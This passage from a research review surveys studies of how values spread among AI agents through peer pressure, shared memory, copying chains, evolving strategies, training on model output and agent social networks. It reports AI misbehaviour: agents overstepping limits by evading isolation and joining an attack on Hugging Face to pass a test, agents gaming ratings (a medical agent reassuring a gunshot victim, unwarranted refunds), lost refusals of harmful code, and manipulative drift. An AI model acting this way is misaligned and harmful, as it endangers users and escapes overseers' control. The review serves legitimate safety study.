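Averaged across all values, β was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen, β averaged 0.45 on values concerned with other people's welfare, such as equality and honesty, and about 0.61 on those concerned with status, security or novelty. On preserving one's public image, β was about 1, which means the agent moved about as far as its peers did.

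Part of this could be a response to confident language. When the peers were told to sound certain without promoting any value, the agent's scores varied by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the peers promoted one. This suggests that about two thirds of the movement came from the content of the peers' answers rather than their confident tone. But the agent was also told to examine the other answers and give an "updated" one, which probably encouraged it to change its answer.

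The researchers also followed a value through a written task. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it, all using Qwen3-8B. Only the planner had instructions to value detachment from worldly concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for detachment scored 7.00 in the outline, 7.00 in the draft and 6.89 in the final piece. When the planner had no such instructions, it scored 3.00 at all three stages. In one piece on careers, the outline's phrase "detachment from materialistic concerns" remained in the final version. The reviser's job was to polish without adding claims, so the experiment shows that agents pass on a value in the work they hand over, but not that they adopt it.

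*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation changes what a model does as well as what it says. Pairs of models from different companies discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. Either both models argued their side, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The researchers then repeated the original question and had the model choose an action that implied a position, such as which tool to use. The table shows how often the model's position changed. The persuasion columns are for attempts that relied on giving information.

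| Model | Opinion, after debate | Action, after debate | Opinion, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Stated opinions changed early in the conversation, while choices of action changed more as it went on. Claude's actions changed more often than its opinions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation from one answer to the next.

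### Bad company and models that resist it

A setting can change a model's behavior even if the other agents have no particular influence. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, separated the effect of the setting from that of the other agents in more than 3,500 three-player games. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate or exploit one another. In some games, all three had the same neutral instructions. In others, one had neutral instructions, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told to win by any means, including lying.

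Before and after each game, the neutral player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. The table shows the change in its scores, which range from 0 to 1, for two of these traits. Machiavellianism here means a readiness to manipulate people.

| Model | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, mixed players | Machiavellianism, all neutral | Machiavellianism, mixed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
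| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.17 | -0.32 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -0.09 | -0.15 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | -0.09 | -0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Llama became much more Machiavellian only in mixed groups. DeepSeek also became more Machiavellian when every player was neutral, by more than half as much as in mixed groups, so competition itself probably accounted for much of its increase. The mix of players made almost no difference to Qwen or GPT-OSS on these traits.

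Repeating the player's instructions at every turn made the fall in Llama's agreeableness larger (0.46). This may be because the instructions described the model as "a competitive game player" and did not mention kindness. When Chang and colleagues added statements of traits the model had shown before the game, its agreeableness fell by only 0.06. The model evidently still had its original tendencies, and statements in its context could bring them back.

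One model in a debate can also resist persuasion much more than the other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a GPT model changed its first verdict in 0.6 per cent of its debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2 per cent. When Claude debated Gemini, the two changed their verdicts about equally often, in roughly a third of cases. In a mixed group, a model that changes its verdict as rarely as GPT did might have much the same effect as the committed agents in the naming game.

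### Who can talk to whom

The equation y = βx + c also predicts what happens when messages pass through several layers of agents. If every agent in the first layer shifts by the same amount, each later layer should shift by β times as much as the one before. After three more layers, 94 per cent of the shift would remain for a value with a β of 0.98, 21 per cent for one with 0.59, and 2 per cent for one with 0.28. In *ValueFlow*, layers of five Qwen agents showed the same ordering. The most susceptible value stayed far from its starting point, and the least susceptible soon returned to it.

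The researchers then altered a single agent and varied the connections. In a chain, each agent reads only the one before it. In a star, a central agent connects the others. A tree branches, a mesh has many cross-links, and in a layered network each agent reads everyone in the previous layer. Averaged over different positions of the altered agent, the final answers moved by the following share of that agent's own shift:

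| Network | Share of the shift that reached the final answers |
|---|---|
| Mesh | 21% |
| Chain | 16% |
| Star | 13% |
| Layered (two versions) | 12% and 11% |
| Tree | 11% |

The altered agent had more influence when it was near the centre and when more of the final agents could receive its messages, directly or through others. It had less influence when it also read many unaltered agents, because their answers diluted the change. For example, if one of five peers shifts by ten points, the average of the five moves by two, and an agent with a β of 0.56 that reads all five moves by about one. If it reads only the peer that shifted, it moves by 5.6. A chain therefore passes values on strongly at each step but to few agents, while a densely connected group reaches many agents but exposes each of them to more competing answers.

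The connections between agents may affect how fast they agree more than what they agree on. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents using GPT-OSS-120B searched a grid for high scores over 15 rounds. Shorter paths between agents could raise their total earnings, but by the last round the shape of the network made no difference. A one-sentence instruction about how to begin changed earnings more than three times as much as the network did.

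That task had better and worse answers. On opinions, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) found that contact between agents with different views can speed up agreement, while networks that mostly link like-minded agents can keep groups apart. The model's own leanings may matter more than either. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that these leanings were the dominant influence in networks of 30 or 60 Qwen, Llama or Gemma agents, although the software kept reminding the agents of their assigned positions, which may have affected this result.

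### What happens when agents keep notes

The largest of these memory experiments found hardly any change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 agents the backgrounds and values of real people from the World Values Survey. The agents talked in pairs about subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, with an average of six conversations each. After each conversation, a program saved a summary to the agent's private memory, including an estimate of how the discussion had affected the agent's values, and added this summary to the agent's later contexts.

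Another model judged the agents' values from what they said. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o agents, 3.9 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 6.4 per cent of Gemma 4 E4B agents expressed different values over their whole history than in their first two conversations. Because the whole history included those two conversations, any change would appear smaller. Each agent also met partners with varied views, whose influences may have cancelled out.

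On the strict measure, more than half of the agents failed to express the values they had received even at the start, so much of the stability probably came from the models' own tendencies rather than from those values. This stability is compatible with the large shifts that Geng and colleagues found, because Geng and colleagues repeated the exact question under discussion, whereas Atif and colleagues looked for a change in an agent's general outlook.

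Memory had much stronger effects when agents used it to record what had worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and condensing its experience into strategies. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

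The researchers also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each recorded past actions and the ratings that followed. With these memories, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often chose what had earned high ratings over what the user or the company needed. A medical agent whose memories showed high ratings for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested made such a choice.

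Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds, testing it with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, then abruptly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is only one run, but it shows how an agent can turn a single recorded success into a general rule, a possibility that equations with a constant bias leave out.

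*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of personal and neutral memories on eight models in 105 professional scenarios. Memories of a user's thrift, impatience or appetite for risk worsened the settings an agent chose for its tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, although these preferences were irrelevant to the task. Neutral memories did so at rates of 0.05 to 0.12. This comparison is important because adding any text to a model's context might disturb its behaviour. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

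These agents drew on their own past or their users' preferences. *Memory Contagion*, a small study by an independent researcher, Liu (2026), tested whether a habit can pass to a different agent through a shared memory store. One agent's saved answers were unusually long because a biased evaluator had picked them. A later agent, which retrieved five of them at a time, also wrote longer answers. Having a model summarise the store reduced the effect by about 84 per cent. The effect appeared only with an older DeepSeek model, and not with DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single run, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities did not pass on in any of 15 controlled runs. Length is hardly a value, but the result suggests that summarising can largely remove a habit of style. A summary made to extract successful strategies, as in Shao's experiment, may still preserve the tendency that causes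 trouble.

### Reach, duration and reversal

A message can spread beyond its recipients if they repeat it. A note in a shared memory can reach any agent that later retrieves it, including agents created after the note was written. A note that many agents retrieve could therefore act like the single teacher in the mathematical models. But the memory experiments measured a note's effect on one reader at a time, so they do not show how many agents a note would influence.

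Shared memory has a clearer advantage in how long its influence lasts. Geng's and Chang's teams questioned each model while the conversation or game was still in its context, so they did not measure any later effect. A saved note can keep influencing models in new sessions until someone deletes it or the search program stops retrieving it.

Deleting the notes should reverse their effect if the weights have not changed, and the models in Shao's experiment behaved acceptably without memories. Leaving the notes in place with a warning works less well. When the researchers told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 66.9 per cent of harmful requests, recovering little more than a quarter of the loss.

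It may be hard to find everything that needs deleting. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a deletion must reach every copy derived from the original, across every agent that read it, and that research on shared memory rarely tests this. Das, Tay and colleagues found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) that values saved in persistent memory can influence a later agent's behavior after many unrelated sessions, and that removing the memory tool reduces this influence but does not end it. If a developer has trained a successor on the agents' transcripts, the values may also be in the new model's weights, and clearing the shared memory can't remove them from there.

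## Experiments over many copying steps and model generations

Most experiments on messages and distillation follow a trait for one or two steps. Over many steps, changes too small to notice individually may cancel out or add up to a large change. Researchers have therefore run much longer series, in which texts pass from agent to agent or whole populations or models replace one another.

### A hundred agents passing on a text

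In the party game telephone, players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a version of this game with copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text.

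To test assertiveness, they wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. All ten covered the same facts, but the language ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Another model rated the texts from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. Over the 1,000 chains, average scores that began between 2.4 and 7.2 converged near 4.4, and the gap between highest and lowest shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The texts that started out assertive still ended slightly higher on average, at 4.54, than the cautious ones, at 4.29.

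The researchers also tracked other features in separate sets of chains.

| Feature | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a news article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Viewpoints in a balanced text on data privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Privacy texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Angry posts that still read mainly as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Disgusted posts that still read mainly as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

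Most of the lost details disappeared within 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges and quotations usually disappeared almost immediately.

A claim can become milder without changing sides, as when "eating meat is certainly wrong" becomes "there are good reasons to think that eating meat is wrong". Ghafouri and Ferrara's political texts are more relevant to values, because they contained arguments for and against building flats or hosting a controversial speaker. After 100 steps, arguments in favour kept 19 per cent of their main points and arguments against kept 20 per cent, so the side an argument took made little difference. Arguments that the researchers had classed as persuasive kept 25 per cent, while weaker ones kept 14 per cent.

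The privacy texts also remained fairly neutral in tone. But on average they kept fewer than one of the three viewpoints, so they could still give a reader a one-sided picture.

The best evidence that a chain can remove a moral judgement comes from a disgusted post that condemned conduct at a former workplace. After 100 steps, 61 per cent of its versions read mainly as hopeful. Anxiety lasted through the chain slightly better than anger, but when the researchers then asked for a version for a human reader, the share that still read as anxious fell from 96 to 27 per cent in one step.

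All these chains used the same model and the same instruction, and asking for "the important parts" encourages shortening. The experiment tracked only the texts, so it doesn't show whether reading a text changed how an agent would act.

### Learning from parents and from everyone else

Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022), in *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection*, simulated populations of 40 simple agents that were not language models. Each agent had rules for choosing one of six actions when it met an object. Only one action was right for each kind of object, and nobody told the agents which. Agents compared their choices in pairs. If they disagreed, their past rewards determined which one changed its rules to match the other.

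At regular intervals, children replaced half of the population. Each child had two parents, who labelled a set of objects with the actions they would choose, including wrong ones. The child learned its first rules from these labels, then interacted mostly with its parents before mixing with everyone else. The table shows how often the agents' final rules gave the right action.

| Interactions between replacements | Parents label no objects | Parents label 40% | Parents label all |
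|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 63% | 66% | 82% |
| 10,001 | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| 20,001 | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| No replacement | 86% | 84% | 81% |

The five-point variation in the bottom row indicates how much chance affects the results, because without children the parents' labels can make no difference. The larger differences suggest that thorough teaching by parents matters when agents have little time to learn from others. With more time, replacing agents can produce better results than keeping a single long-lived generation. Agents stop learning once they all agree, even if they are wrong, and newcomers with different rules start the learning again.

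The researchers then switched off all learning after the parents' first lesson. Accuracy improved over the generations only if successful agents were more likely to become parents. Allowing only the two most successful agents to have children raised final accuracy by 16.5 points compared with choosing parents at random. With later learning switched back on, the choice of parents made no clear difference. During this later learning, adults interacted with their own and other agents' children as well as with each other, so the transmission was not purely horizontal.

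Rewards helped the right actions spread in this simulation. Values have no correct answer of this kind, so the same process could just as easily spread whatever values its users rewarded.

### Inherited strategies in a donation game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play a game in which generosity benefits the group but leaves the giver with less. Twelve agents played 12 rounds in random pairs. One agent in each pair decided how much of its resources to donate, and the other received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round.

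Each agent wrote a strategy before playing. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. The agents in each run were copies of one model with fixed weights, so these were generations of written strategies, not of models.

On average over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative. Two of the five Claude runs failed to build cooperation. In those two runs, first-generation agents donated on average 44 and 47 per cent of their resources, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs. The researchers suspect that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

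Generous strategies may have spread because the agents using them did well. But Claude may also have tended to add generosity when it rewrote a strategy, and GPT-4o may have tended to remove it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with random replacement, though for arithmetic instead of generosity. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their standing instructions, solved problems for 25 rounds. Wrong answers cost money in one market, and every token cost money in another. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a variation of a successful agent's instructions for its replacement. In a third condition,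 a program replaced two agents per round at random, so success made no difference.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original lines of descent left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

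The rise in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the first market. This makes biased rewriting a serious possibility in the donation game too.

Selection clearly caused the collapse in the second market. Agents there earned 100 units per answer and paid one unit per token, so an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer used up its starting balance of 1,000 units in five rounds. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, and the agents had no information about how their pay was set. Accuracy fell because the agents that wrote little also calculated badly. A company that keeps whichever agents are cheapest to run could lose careful checking in the same way.

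*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) later tested newer models on a related game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. A simulation then copied successful players in a population of 12 until all of them had the same attitude.

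When the attitudes started in equal shares, aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were close to an earlier study's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer matters more than the model generation. That would fit stable vertical transmission. But the models wrote aggressive strategies because the researcher asked for them, so the test measures how well each attitude performs more than which one a model would choose.

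*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found differences between model versions. Older models in most families tended to count any refusal to donate against the person who refused. Newer ones moved toward a rule that excuses refusing to help someone with a bad reputation.

### Models trained on their own text

The language models' weights stayed fixed in all of these games. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which repeated training on model output can cause. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) summarises it as a progressive loss of rare content.

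Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one text in 1,000 expresses an unusual moral view, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 texts sampled from the current one. The probability that none of them contains the view is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If the next model doesn't learn the view from anywhere else, its successors are unlikely to recover it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic cause: models express common views more often than those views appear in their training text. Each round of training on model output then increases the share of common views further.

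Proskurina and colleagues tested whether repeated training on model-written text strengthens gender stereotypes. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies written by the previous round's model. In some series, each round continued from the previous round's weights, while in others it started again from the same earlier model. The generating model either continued a human-written biography from its opening or wrote a new one after seeing three human-written examples.

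The researchers then asked each model to identify people's professions from human biographies. The bias score in the table reflects differences in accuracy between men and women, and 0 means no difference. The last column gives the score on a four-option general knowledge test, which was 42.1 per cent before the five rounds.

| Training and source of text | Bias before | Bias after one round | Bias after five rounds | Knowledge after five rounds |
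|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued weights, completed openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued weights, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Fresh start, completed openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Fresh start, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

Bias rose in the first round in every series, before general knowledge had fallen much. The errors followed existing stereotypes, for example about nurses and professors. Bias grew almost steadily only in the last series in the table, and even there it dipped slightly in the fifth round. In the first series, bias hardly changed between the first and third rounds, then jumped in the fourth. In the second, it peaked at 18.8 and then fell as the model's knowledge dropped to the level of guessing, so the fall may reflect general damage to the model more than greater fairness. In the third, nearly all of the increase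 came in the first round.

Other work also gives mixed results. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites an experiment in which repeatedly continuing a text increased bias by 15 to 30 per cent over several generations. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that the change in bias in image classifiers depended on the images, the model's design and the quality of the generator.

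### Drift, convergence or growth

A simple equation covers the three things that can happen to a trait over many steps. Let d be its distance from some balance point, such as an assertiveness score of 4.4. After one step, the distance is

d' = kd + e

where k is a constant and e is a random error that averages zero. If k is between 0 and 1, differences fade and every chain converges on the balance point. If k is 1, nothing pulls the trait in either direction and it drifts at random. If k is above 1, an initial difference grows until something limits it.

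Convergence appeared when one model repeatedly applied the same instruction to a text. A constant k of 0.98 would be enough to produce the narrowing that Ghafouri and Ferrara found over 100 steps, but a single-step test could easily miss a pull of 2 per cent.

As in the Moran model, drift matters most in small populations where success has little influence on what gets copied. In Pilgrim and colleagues' condition without selection, chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the original lines of descent. Chance also seems to have played a large role in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation when eight of the 12 players started aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Under these conditions, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, a range that includes the 67 per cent expected by chance.

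Small initial differences grow only if something favours whatever is already common or successful. This may have happened in the Claude runs of the donation game, where small differences in initial generosity preceded very different outcomes. Training that exaggerates the majority view would also make differences grow, though human text in the training data can limit this.

Suppose 60 per cent of human texts take one side of a question, a lean of 10 points from an even split, and each round of training multiplies the lean in its data by 1.1. If every later model trains only on its predecessor's output, the tenth model takes that side 76 per cent of the time, and the share is still rising. If a fraction h of each later model's training text is human and the rest comes from its predecessor, then k, the factor by which the predecessor's lean carries over, becomes 1.1(1-h). The lean levels off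 if k is below 1, which requires h to be above about 9 per cent. The share taking that side settles at 68 per cent if a fifth of the text is human, and at 62 per cent if half is.

No single share of human text is therefore safe for every model. If training multiplied the lean by 1.5, human text would have to exceed a third of the total to stop the growth. Proskurina and colleagues review research that likewise found that enough human data can prevent or weaken model collapse, but the result depends on the proportion kept and on how the rest is generated. In their own series where the model completed the openings of biographies, people had written nearly half of the text in an average biography, and the bias score still rose. However, the openings came from the same biographies each time, so they added no new human text.

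## Observation of released models and deployed agents

Experiments show that values can pass between AI systems under controlled conditions. To learn how often this happens outside experiments, researchers have to observe models and agents already in use. They have studied a website where developers share models and a social network where agents post messages. Many of the shared models resemble one another, as do many of the posts, but resemblance alone doesn't show that one system influenced another.

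### Family trees of public models

Hugging Face is a website from which anyone can download AI models. A developer who uploads a model can name its parent and say whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models, including language, image and speech models, and linked them into family trees.

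The tree that starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 is fairly small, with 147 models in five generations. Eighteen of them descend directly from IBM's model, 13 as quantized copies and five as fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children.

Most fine-tuned models on the site are close to the top of their family tree. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent. Of these, 40,922 (21 per cent) also had a grandparent, and 10,965 (6 per cent) had a great-grandparent. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

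About 120 million pairs of models were siblings, meaning they were fine-tuned from the same parent. That is an average of roughly 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model. Descent is therefore concentrated, and some popular parents must have well over a thousand children each.

These trees resemble the single-teacher case in the mathematical models, where many learners share one source. To reach most of its recorded descendants, a value in a popular base model has to survive only one round of further training, which is easier than surviving the many rounds of a long lineage.

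Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of descent. Laufer and colleagues expect that merging could join nearly all the recorded families into one network if it becomes more popular. Merging normally works only between models with a common base, so some of those links would probably connect branches whose relationship nobody had recorded.

The trees show only what developers declare. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, for example, count as separate families because Alibaba released each as its own base model. The four recorded relationships also leave out distillation, so DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models would appear as children of Qwen, and the trees would not show that R1 generated their training answers.

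### Why siblings can be more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also measured how much related models resemble each other. They compared the models' metadata, including licence, supported languages and task, and separately compared the developers' written descriptions. Members of a family were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

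Random changes would produce the opposite result, since two siblings have had two chances to diverge and a parent and child only one. The changes must therefore tend to go the same way. Suppose each child changes some feature with probability μ (the Greek letter mu), and every child that changes it adopts the same new version. A child then matches its parent with probability 1-μ, and two siblings match with probability

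(1-μ)² + μ²

If μ, the probability that a child makes the change, is 0.15, a child matches its parent 85 per cent of the time and its sibling 74.5 per cent. If μ is 0.8, it matches its parent 20 per cent of the time and its sibling 68 per cent. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only if more than half of the children make the change.

Licences changed in about 15 per cent of cases and tasks in 23 per cent. Neither change could explain the result alone, unless it was concentrated in certain families. More likely, most children acquire some features from the software their developers use. About 30 per cent of derived models were described with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a child's description was on average about half as long as its parent's. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, often only English.

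None of this measures values, because the records don't show how a model answers questions. But the same reasoning would apply to values. Bhatia and colleagues found that common sets of sample conversations can quickly shift a model's opinions. If many developers fine-tune one base model on the same conversations, their models could share opinions that the base model never had. Researchers who surveyed these sibling models and found that they agreed might then wrongly attribute the shared opinions to the base model.

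### Do agents on Moltbook change one another?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with comments, votes and communities for particular subjects. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the participants as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools that also do work elsewhere. When the paper appeared, Moltbook claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments.

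Agents could be very active on a site and still have little influence on one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a site can look sociable even when most posts get no response, or when many agents are reacting separately to the same popular post. It therefore proposes looking for repeated exchanges between the same agents and for conversations that continue beyond a single reply.

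*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents' posts changed after contact with others. When an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared the 20 posts it had written before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. They used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers to calculate how similar each set was to the post the agent had commented on. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer to that post. The results were similar when the researchers replaced that post with random posts from the same day.

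Votes also had no visible effect on what agents wrote about. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and identified the most and least popular 30 per cent in each group. The agent's next ten posts were no closer to its popular ones than would be expected if the votes had been shuffled at random. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average subject matter as toward it, and no set of agents remained influential from day to day.

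This is good evidence against a strong and lasting influence on what agents write about, but weaker evidence about values. An agent that always posts about programming could become more cynical about its users without changing the subject, and a measure of overall meaning might barely change. Agents may also read many posts without commenting, so the posts they commented on are only part of what could have influenced them.

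*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more signs of influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and what they wrote then drifted away from the personality stated in their profiles. They adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others didn't follow them. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, although agents usually withdrew instead of escalating a quarrel.

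The two papers measured different things, so both may be right. An agent can post more without changing its subject, and it can drift from its stated personality without moving toward the posts that earned votes. A hostile reply does not require a lasting change in the agent, because the earlier hostile post may be in its context. The adoption of community habits is better evidence of horizontal transmission, but agents that already fit a community may also post there more often.

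*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) favours the short-lived explanation. It examined OpenClaw, the software that runs most Moltbook agents, and concluded that these agents lack persistent social memory. Agents that seem to learn from others may therefore only be responding to text they have just read. Phrases and ideas can still circulate because agents read one another's replies. The opinions in De Marzo's simulated groups persisted in much the same way, without any agent remembering them.

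Li and colleagues, by contrast, list memory among the features of Moltbook's agents, though they report that the agents share no memory. An agent may keep notes for its work but save nothing about the other agents it meets. In the experiments on shared memory, influence lasted when software saved it and returned it to a later context. Ordinary posting on Moltbook may often lack that step.

### Instructions, shared models and human operators

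The clearest changes in agents' behaviour on Moltbook came from the platform's own instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that firm limits in these instructions changed behaviour overnight, while softer advice had little effect. The volume of posts, comments and spam and the use of upvotes all shifted when the instructions changed. This is fast one-to-many transmission, although following a posting limit barely counts as holding a value.

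Other habits, namely a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same whatever the instructions said. The paper attributes them to the underlying models. This is plausible because millions of agents can run on a few models, and two agents with the same weights would use the same favourite phrases even if neither had read the other's posts. This need not conflict with the finding that posts remained varied in meaning, since agents can write about many subjects in the same style.

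People may account for some of the remaining differences between agents. Each agent registers with a digital key, and linking it to a human operator is optional. The key shows that a program can post, but not who decided what it would say. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that agents "may operate autonomously" and urges caution in interpreting data from such a new platform.

Li and colleagues state that no human users take part in the interaction. Their random and shuffled comparisons control for shared topics and for chance, but can't detect whether an operator told an agent what to write. Such instructions could make the agents' influence on each other look weaker or stronger than it is. An agent that keeps promoting its operator's project would look resistant to its peers, while two agents whose operators read the same news might seem to influence each other.

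### Coordination in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part in the attack.

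The report is clearer evidence of coordination on a task than of values spreading. Before they made contact, the agents already shared the goal of passing a test that many of them had found impossible. METR concluded that they joined the attack because they expected it to help them pass and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

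That inclination may have been in their weights from the start. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that most of the activity came from a single internal model and about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. To show that contact had changed the agents' values, researchers would need to compare them with copies that had never seen the board, and test both groups on unrelated tasks.

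### What population data can reveal

Some agents on the same message board created personal inboxes where others could leave messages, a harmless habit that shows how copying and independent invention can look alike. METR believes that two agents invented the idea separately, about five hours apart. Later, an agent saw another's inbox and deliberately made one like it. The investigators used records of the agents' reasoning to tell these cases apart, which they could not have done from the inboxes alone.

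Anthropologists face this problem when they try to infer from a group's customs how its members learned them. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* tested how much such data can reveal. It simulated small populations with five age groups, in which people acquired traits by different routes, and measured how far the results of any two routes overlapped. The overlap ranges from 0, where the results never look alike, to 1, where they are indistinguishable.

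The table gives the overlaps for a population of 50 in which people interacted often and new variants were common. The snapshot records how many people have each variant at one moment. The other measure is the average time a variant remains the most common.

| Routes compared | Overlap in a snapshot | Overlap in how long a variant leads |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical and horizontal | 0.63 | 0 |
| Vertical and oblique | 0.60 | 0.39 |
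| Vertical and learning from anyone | 0.61 | 0 |
| Horizontal and oblique | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Horizontal and learning from anyone | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Oblique and learning from anyone | 0.39 | 0 |

If two routes are equally likely beforehand, even the best guess has an error rate of half the overlap between them. A researcher with only a snapshot would therefore confuse vertical with horizontal transmission nearly a third of the time. In this simulation, a record of change over time would separate those two routes completely. But when people interacted less and new variants were rare, a researcher could not reliably distinguish any of the routes with either kind of data.

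Real populations usually combine routes, which makes the routes harder to identify. Even with data on change over time, the researchers could reliably distinguish an equal mixture of horizontal and oblique transmission only from purely vertical transmission. They recommend using population data to rule out unlikely routes rather than to identify the one responsible.

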